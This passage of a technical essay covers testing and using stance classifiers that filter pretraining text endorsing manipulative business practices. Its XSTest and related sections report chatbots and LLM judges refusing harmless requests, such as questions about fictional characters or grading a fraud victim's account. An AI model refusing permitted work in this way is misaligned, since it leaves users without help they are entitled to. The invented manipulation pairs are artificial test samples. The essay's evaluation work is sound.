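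As with the rubric, researchers need a separate development set for the classifier, so that they can study its mistakes and add similar documents to the training data without using the final test set.

Publishing the final set as plain web pages is also risky, because a future judge or embedding model might be trained on those pages and then tested on the same examples.

### Matched pairs and hard positives

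Even with good documents, it can be hard to tell why a classifier made a mistake, because a court record differs from a sales guide in many ways. *Matched pairs*, like the two sentences about the restarting clock in the previous section, isolate the author's stance by reversing it with a small edit. This invented pair is about obstructed cancellation:

> Members who want to leave have to ring on a weekday morning. Keep it that way. About a third of them give up and go on paying.

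> Members who want to leave have to ring on a weekday morning. Put a stop to it. About a third of them give up and go on paying.

Both versions admit that the obstacle works, so a classifier that treats effectiveness as approval will flag both. The next pair is about buying a car:

> If the dealer hesitates, mention a better offer. There needn't be one, and hardly anyone asks for proof.

> If the dealer mentions a better offer, hesitate. There needn't be one, and hardly anyone asks for proof.

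The first version teaches the buyer to lie, and the second warns the buyer that the dealer may be lying. They use the same words apart from two verb endings, so a classifier that only counts words can hardly separate them.

A pair should count as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right. A classifier that ignores the edit gives both versions the same label, so it gets half the passages right but none of the pairs. Reporting how often the endorsing version gets the higher score is also useful, because a classifier may rank the two versions correctly even when both scores are on the same side of the threshold. In that case, moving the threshold may help.

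Pairs are also useful for training. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a taxonomy of 2,940 subcategories in which every harmful one has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary. The counterparts are realistic requests, such as those of a journalist or a teacher. The report also distinguishes mistakes on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from mistakes on ordinary requests, and the training data has different harmless examples for each. A classifier for endorsement also needs both kinds of example, since hard negatives don't cover ordinary text such as recipes.

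A classifier that never flags anything would pass every test made of hard negatives. The test set therefore needs hard positives, such as this invented line from a company memo:

> To support renewals, accept cancellations by telephone only, and set the line's opening hours with retention in mind.

The test should include hard positives in every genre where they can occur, such as a memoir that promotes the author's tricks, teaching notes that recommend them, and a money column that advises inventing a rival quote to get cheaper insurance. Otherwise a classifier could pass by treating all memoirs and money columns as harmless.

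### HateCheck and XSTest

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of test for hate speech classifiers. It borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check one behaviour at a time. The researchers drew up a list of 59 behaviours from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then kept 29, each with its own set of short test cases.

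Eighteen of the tests cover hateful text, including threats, slurs, dehumanising claims and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles it, such as slurs reclaimed by the people they target, swearing at nobody in particular, negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") and replies that quote hate to condemn it. Each harmless case is a small edit of a hateful one. Five annotators checked every case, and the final set had 3,728 cases.

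The table shows the percentage of cases that three classifiers got right. BERT was fine-tuned on tweets, while Perspective and SiftNinja were commercial services.

| Cases | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless | 36.0 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

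Perspective handled swearing well, but it called 84% of the condemnations hateful. SiftNinja did very well on the harmless cases because it flagged almost nothing, which is clear only from its results on the hateful cases. BERT flagged most critics, which could not have been predicted from its macro-F1 of about 0.71 on its ordinary test set.

These results are from 2020 and early 2021, and all three systems are out of date, though the method is less dated. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness.

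*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a dangerous second meaning, such as "coke" in a question about where to buy a can of it. Others involve figures of speech, video games, definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, to catch chatbots that answer everything.

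Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. A Mistral model refused almost none, but it answered even the most unsafe questions. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions, or 6.4%, but 13 of those 16 were about fictional characters, and it refused 52% of the questions of that type. In a test of business writing, an overall rate can also hide a high failure rate on one type of text.

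### What has followed them

Researchers have since extended both tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and tested newer models, including OpenAI's o3. Before fine-tuning, the models still did worst on text that quotes or refers to hate to condemn it. Fine-tuning on hate speech data narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. This is a good reason to expect even newer models to make the same mistake with quoted sales scripts.

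Ng and colleagues also report that native speakers found that 72% of a sample of test cases written by language models met every quality criterion, compared with at least 83% of the cases that people had translated or edited. The model-written cases often failed to test what they were supposed to, scoring between 0.47 and 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, depending on the language. If a model writes hard negatives or matched pairs, people should therefore check every one.

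XSTest has led to larger sets of safe questions, many of them written by language models, according to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025). That study covers a related problem, models that refuse classification tasks. An LLM judge might also refuse to grade a victim's account of a fraud, and such refusals need their own label, as unreadable answers do.

Recent work still reports harmless and harmful cases separately. For example, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses XSTest to check whether a model became safer only by refusing more of everything. One model it tested refused 76% of the unsafe questions and 9.2% of the safe ones.

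In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, including XSTest, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 92% of the harmful items but also 85% of the harmless ones, so it would have looked impressive on a test without harmless items. Two better models had nearly the same accuracy but made different mistakes. Qwen2.5 32B (86.4% accurate) flagged 19% of the harmless items and missed 9% of the harmful ones, while GPT-5.4 mini (85.6% accurate) flagged 10% and missed 19%. For a filter meant to avoid flagging critics, GPT-5.4 mini's mistakes would be preferable.

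An LLM judge can fail such tests too, even if its rubric distinguishes discussion from endorsement. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes apply a broad notion of what is unsafe instead of the criterion in their instructions. Some blocked requests that mention harmful procedures, even though the criterion allowed those requests.

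None of these tests covers business or advice writing, and most of their cases are much shorter than a web page. A new test can copy their structure, but their scores are no substitute for testing a classifier on full documents about the target practices.

### How many documents does the test need?

The sample size depends on how precisely researchers want to know the false-positive rate. For a 95% confidence interval with a margin of m on either side of a rate p, the usual approximation is

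n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m².

If the rate is about 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,500 documents. That sample would contain only about 15 mistakes, so a *Wilson interval*, which Stranisci and colleagues use for their filters, is more reliable than the simple formula. For 15 mistakes in 1,500 documents, the interval runs from 0.6% to 1.6%.

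The formula assumes that the documents are independent. If 1,500 documents come from 150 websites, ten from each, and mistakes within a site have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The set then gives the same precision as about 540 independent documents, and the margin grows to 0.8 points. Taking one or two documents per site avoids most of this problem.

Half a point is also less precise than it sounds. With 0.5% prevalence and 80% recall, a false-positive rate of 0.5% gives a precision of 45%, but a rate of 1.5% gives only 21%. A much larger random sample would narrow this range, and it doesn't require much more reading. Only a flagged document can be a false positive. In a random sample of 15,000 documents, the classifier would flag about 210 at a false-positive rate of 1%, and annotators would have to read only those. The margin shrinks to about 0.16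 points. (They should read some unflagged documents as well, so that they can't guess the classifier's answer.)

This shortcut doesn't work for the hard negatives, because nobody knows which of the collected documents endorse a practice until people have read them all. About 250 hard positives are enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within 5 points. The 1,500 hard negatives, 250 hard positives and 210 flagged documents total just under 2,000, which would cost about $5,000 to label at the rates assumed in the previous section, though long court records would cost more.

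Dividing 1,500 hard negatives among nine kinds of writing leaves about 167 of each. If the classifier flagged 10% of the memoirs, the margin of error would be 4.6 points. If it flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. A sample this size is enough to find serious failures but not to certify a 1% rate for each kind, which would take about 13,500 documents in total. Hu found that about 100 items per benchmark were enough to rank the models reliably, so a smaller set can show which of several very different classifiers is best.

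### Results by genre and register

Researchers should report the false-positive rate on hard negatives for each genre, with the number of documents and a confidence interval. The average over all nine genres means little by itself, since it depends on how many documents the researchers collected from each. They also shouldn't combine the hard-negative rate with the rate for random documents.

In an audit by Stranisci and colleagues, a word list used in building the C4 corpus flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender, counting only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. An overall rate would have hidden this difference. A filter for business writing could likewise remove a disproportionate share of victims' accounts.

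Researchers can use a test for two proportions to check whether the flag rates of two genres really differ. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) uses one to compare how often models call genuine entertainment and hard news fake. If a classifier flags 17 of 167 memoirs and 7 of 167 court records, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. But nine genres make 36 pairs, so one or two would probably appear significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone. Researchers should either choose a few comparisons in advance or correct for the number they make.

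Results also need breaking down by register, since genre alone can point to the wrong cause. In this invented example, the table shows how many harmless documents the classifier flagged:

| | How-to style | Formal style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer advice | 24 of 120 (20%) | 1 of 47 (2%) | 25 of 167 (15%) |
| Research on dark patterns | 6 of 30 (20%) | 3 of 137 (2%) | 9 of 167 (5%) |

Consumer advice does worse in the totals only because more of it is written as instructions. Within each style, the two genres have the same rate. The classifier therefore needs more training examples of critics who write like salespeople, including researchers who explain their findings as a list of tips. Adding formal consumer reports would probably not help.

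## What can the scores be used for?

A developer can use the scores to measure a corpus or to change it. To measure it, the developer only needs to know how often the classifier is wrong, and can then correct the total. Changing the corpus is harder because each mistake removes or alters a particular document.

### Correcting the count

In the previous section's example, a classifier flagged 2.39% of a corpus in which only 0.5% of documents endorsed a target practice. Let *t* be the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The classifier flags a fraction *r* of the endorsing documents and a fraction *f* of the rest, so

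flagged share = r × t + f × (1 − t).

Solving for *t* gives

t = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 2.39% of documents, the true share is (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 0.5%.

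The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate, *f*. If *f* is 2.3%, the estimate falls to about 0.1%, and at 2.4% it is negative. Recall matters much less. If it is 70% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only to 0.57%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this when estimating what share of views go to posts that break its rules. An LLM labels a sample of posts every day, and the team tunes its prompt mainly to avoid false positives. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the example above, the false-positive rate is more than four fifths of the measured share. They also don't trust a sudden rise until someone has checked it, because labelling errors inflate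 estimates for rare categories.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the denominator, r − f, before trusting a corrected figure, because a small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. That check isn't enough for a rare attribute. The estimate here is fragile even though the denominator is large, at 0.78.

### Reading a random sample

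A safer method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses a random sample of the corpus labelled by people. Researchers measure how far the classifier overcounts in the sample, then subtract that from the share it flags in the whole corpus. Suppose the classifier flags 2.39% of the corpus. In a sample of 5,000 documents, it flags 122 (2.44%), and people judge 26 (0.52%) to be endorsing. The classifier overcounts by 1.92 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.39 − 1.92, or 0.47%.

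*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that confidence intervals built from a classifier's scores and a sample of annotators' labels are valid without any assumptions about the classifier, provided the sample is random. The interval describes the share of endorsing text that these annotators would find if they labelled everything, so it doesn't correct for a rubric they misunderstood.

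A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. The table gives the 95% margin of error for 5,000 human labels, assuming a very large corpus with the rates above. The first four rows use variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), and the last uses the standard formula for stratified sampling.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
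|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the sample | ±0.51 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.40 |
| Human labels alone, ignoring the classifier | ±0.20 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.18 |
| Human labels, with flagged documents over-sampled | ±0.11 |

When the true share is 0.5%, the Rogan–Gladen interval includes zero, and using the human labels alone works better than either of the first two methods. Most of what the classifier flags is harmless, so using its count adds more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the classifier's count between zero and one to make the interval as narrow as possible. Here the best weight is about 0.17, and the resulting interval is only slightly narrower than the one from the human labels alone.

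The last row uses the classifier to choose which documents people label. They label about 1,100 flagged documents and 3,900 unflagged ones, then weight each group by its share of the corpus, as in the earlier example with score bands. A simple random sample would need about 15,000 labels to achieve the same margin of error. That margin is only approximate because the 3,900 unflagged documents would contain about four that endorse manipulation or exploitation.

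Dobi and colleagues extend this idea by drawing each post with a probability proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small constant so that low-scoring posts can still be drawn. They then weight each label by the inverse of that probability, so poor risk scores widen the interval but don't bias the estimate. For a pretraining corpus, length in tokens is the natural substitute for views. A 100,000-word book on wearing customers down makes up far more of the training data than a 400-word post, but a count of documents treats them as equal.

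A classifier will look more accurate than it is when tested on the same human labels it was trained on. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by training on part of the labels, measuring the errors on the rest, and repeating with different parts until every label has been used for both. They find that this gives better confidence intervals than setting aside one fixed part for training.

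### Comparing two corpora

Error rates measured on one corpus may be wrong for another. Suppose 0.5% of documents endorse a target practice in both a news archive and a collection of company blogs. The classifier has a false-positive rate of 3% on the news, because reporters quote manipulators, and 1% on the blogs. A researcher who assumes a false-positive rate of 2% for both will estimate that 1.8% of the news documents and less than 0% of the blog documents endorse the practice, and will wrongly conclude that endorsement is more common in the news.

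Fiedler found an error of this kind in real data. Two LLM judges marked the answers Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave to biology questions. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the judges were much worse at marking its answers, and their raw marks put it 12 to 13 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened this false gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other. The intervals around all these estimates excluded zero. Each corpus in a comparison therefore needs its own human-labelled sample.

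### Removing, down-weighting, tagging and rewriting

A developer can use the scores to decide what to do with each document in the corpus. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) defines several options. *Filtering* removes documents that score badly. *Reward-weighted regression* keeps all the text but gives badly scoring passages less weight. *Conditional training* keeps all the text at full weight and puts a tag in front of each passage, so that the model learns which kind it is reading. A developer can also have a language model rewrite the document.

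| Action | If the document is really criticism | If the classifier misses an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The criticism disappears | It stays at full strength |
| Down-weight | The model learns less from the criticism | It stays at nearly full strength |
| Tag | The model associates the criticism with the warning | The model sees the advice among text marked as normal |
| Rewrite | A paraphrase replaces the critic's own account | It stays as written |

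The threshold should depend on these costs. Suppose that acting on a harmless document costs *a*, and leaving an endorsing one alone costs *b*. If *p* is the probability that a document endorses a target practice, acting is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means when

p > a / (a + b).

A developer who thinks that deleting a document that criticizes manipulation is four times as bad as keeping one that endorses it should delete only documents that score above 0.8. If the same developer is tagging documents and considers a missed endorsement four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2. These ratios are invented, and the thresholds are right only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of documents scored 0.8 do endorse manipulation.

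False positives matter most when the scores are used to remove text, because the model never trains on what was removed. A badly chosen threshold matters less for down-weighting, because the weight can fall gradually as the score rises. If a document with score *s* gets the weight e^(−3s), one that scores 0.1 keeps 74% of its weight and one that scores 0.9 keeps 7%. Tagging keeps all the text, so false positives do less harm, unless the developer later uses the tag to steer the model. If victims' accounts of fraud were tagged and the model learned to avoid tagged material, it might avoid the subject when a victim asks for help.

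Rewriting can damage a harmless page in less obvious ways. Maini and colleagues give the example of a caption to a photograph of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption identifies the victims as Black and says that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. A language model rewrote it as a conversation between a parent and a child. The published part of the conversation mentions racism but leaves out the place, the date and who the victims were. With real sales advice, the more likely fault is that the rewriter adds a disclaimer and leaves the instructions intact.

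### Clarke's proposal

In *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, an essay written as a final project for a course on AI alignment, Clarke (2024) suggested deleting some pretraining texts and rewriting others to keep traits such as deception and power-seeking out of a model. An LLM would score each text from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be undesirable. Texts above a high threshold would be deleted, those between a lower threshold and the high one would go to an LLM for revision, and the rest would stay as they are.

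Clarke published a small program that does this but had no time to train a model on the result, so the proposal is untested. He estimates that processing the data would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. He also concedes that a model trained without deceptive language might be worse at detecting deception.

Clarke's method uses the score to decide how drastic the treatment should be, but the score measures how sure the judge is. A score of 60 could mean that the judge can't tell whether a page is satire. The method would rewrite that page, even though the rewriter has no better way to tell what the author meant. It would make more sense to use the probability of endorsement to decide whether to act, and the endorsement grade and the severity of the practice to decide how.

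### What happened when researchers trained on the results

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters each, adding one safety measure at a time. They gave each model ordinary safety tuning, then trained it further on school maths problems, which tends to weaken that tuning. Finally, they recorded how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
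|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing requests based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same pages | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

Removal alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But because their rubric marks pages down for tone and topic as well as advice, the filter also removed much harmless text, including criticism. A filter that removed only endorsements would leave plenty of text about manipulation and might have a different effect.

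Tagging harmful text during pretraining made a large difference. The tags appeared at random positions and took up 5% of the text's length. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Adding the tags only during later tuning left the success rate at around 30%, so they have to be in the pretraining data. Part of the gain also comes from the search procedure, and a developer who only cleans data wouldn't get that part.

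*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, also found that removal alone does badly. The researchers trained models on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added rewritten pages and refusals. With ordinary text generation, the models trained on only safe text throughout were the least safe before any tuning, and those that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest. When the search procedure used the tags, introducing them from the start worked best.

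These experiments tested whether a model obeys harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or malware, but not whether it would suggest a fake deadline on its own initiative when a shop owner asks for ways to raise sales.

### When toxic data helped

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0 to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice, then tried to make the models less toxic with either instructions or *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity.

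| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but every treatment made it less toxic than the clean model. Weakly steering the 4chan model left it less toxic than strongly steering the clean one, and did less damage to its general language ability. The benefit of steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Li and colleagues propose that a model which has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so suppressing it disturbs other abilities less. In line with this, simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity detected toxicity better after training on 4chan.

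The result resembles one from the first section, where a model trained on stories of misbehaving AI did better after tuning than one trained on unfiltered data. Li and colleagues' result may not carry over to polite manipulation. 4chan posts are easy to tell from ordinary text, but a guide to fake timers reads like any other guide for shops, so adding more such guides to the training data might not give the model a distinct concept of manipulation. Li and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective, which would miss such a guide.

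The results for image generators are less encouraging. According to *No Safe Dose* (2026), more unsafe images in the training data led to more unsafe output, and filtering them out had a negligible effect on quality. But later fine-tuning reversed part of the gain from filtering, raising the rate of unsafe output for every model even when all the new images were safe.

### Would a filtered model still recognise manipulation?

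A chatbot never trained on sales scripts could be worse at answering a shopper who asks whether anything is wrong with a salesman's messages. Li and colleagues' results support this worry, since their models got better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose.

A model could still learn to recognize manipulation after text endorsing it is filtered out, because critics also describe manipulation and usually explain why it works. A filter based on stance would keep consumer advice, court records and exposés, many of which quote manipulative scripts at length. But if the classifier mistakes most criticism for endorsement, the filter will remove the warnings along with the examples. Tagging or down-weighting text instead of deleting it avoids much of this risk. A developer could check for harm by comparing how well models trained with and without the filter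 identify hard positives.

### Whose business morality?

Any filter of this kind favours somebody's view of business. For example, people disagree about whether bluffing is acceptable, and a company that deletes every defence of it from its training data decides the question for all its users, usually without their knowledge.

Developers should act only on practices that few people defend, such as targeting the recently bereaved, and leave contested ones alone. Separate labels for each practice make this easy. An unfiltered corpus isn't neutral either, since it overrepresents whoever publishes most, including people selling marketing advice. That is a reason to be careful about what the corpus contains, but it doesn't entitle a developer to decide which side of a contested question the model learns. Developers can also express their views on bluffing when they tune the assistant, where a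 mistake is much easier to reverse.

### The censor's toolkit

The objection from *Position* is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the developer's intentions. *Position* cites reporting that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of keywords that conflict with official values. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Western models also give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, which *Position* attributes to the state's influence over the text available in that language.

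A censor could use a stance classifier to delete only the pages that condemn a massacre, which would leave a model that discusses the subject fluently and takes the government's side. Users would find this harder to notice than the gap left by a keyword list that deletes every page mentioning the massacre. *Position* notes that filtering out viewpoints takes more skill than filtering out keywords, but that better language models are making it easier.

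*Position* also considers the objection that governments have simpler methods, such as banning foreign models, and that courts and legislation protect people in democracies. It answers that many countries have no such laws, and that in the United States the constitution might even protect a company that slants its own model. It accepts that alignment research should continue, but calls for disclosure of training data and methods, at least to independent auditors, for standard tests of what a model suppresses, and for enough competing models that no single company's choices prevail.

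Keeping a rubric for sales tactics secret would do little to stop a censor, because researchers have already published the working prompt for political stance that Ceron and colleagues used. Secrecy would mainly prevent outsiders from checking what the developer removed. On balance, the censorship objection is a strong argument for being open and for tagging text rather than deleting it, but a weak argument against measuring a corpus.

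### What to publish

Developers often describe their filters only in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists removing sexual content and personal data and says that future filtering will include detection "for individual harms". If those harms come to include manipulation, outsiders will need more detail than this to judge the filter.

Maini and colleagues propose a *data safety report card* for every new dataset. The card would show how the dataset's safety scores are distributed and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. It could show the distribution of endorsement grades in the same way, but phrase counts would miss politely worded advice to manipulate or exploit people, just as word lists do.

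A report card for endorsement should include the full rubric with its version number, the threshold, and what the developer did with flagged documents. It should give the estimated share for each practice, labelled as raw or corrected. Fiedler's checklist adds the judge's error rates, the size of the human-labelled sample, whether several comparisons use the same sample, and which sources of random variation the intervals cover. The report card should also give the false-positive rate on each kind of hard negative.

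Samples of removed text are the most useful thing for a developer to publish, because readers can judge them without trusting the developer's labels. The samples have to be random, and ideally an outsider should draw them. If a random sample of 300 removed documents contains none that criticize manipulation or exploitation, such documents very probably make up less than about 1% of everything removed. Copyright and privacy may prevent a developer from reprinting whole pages, but it can still publish their URLs and give auditors the text.

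Publishing the classifier would let marketers and others reword their pages until they pass the filter. This is a reason to release the rubric and the samples but give only auditors access to the classifier.
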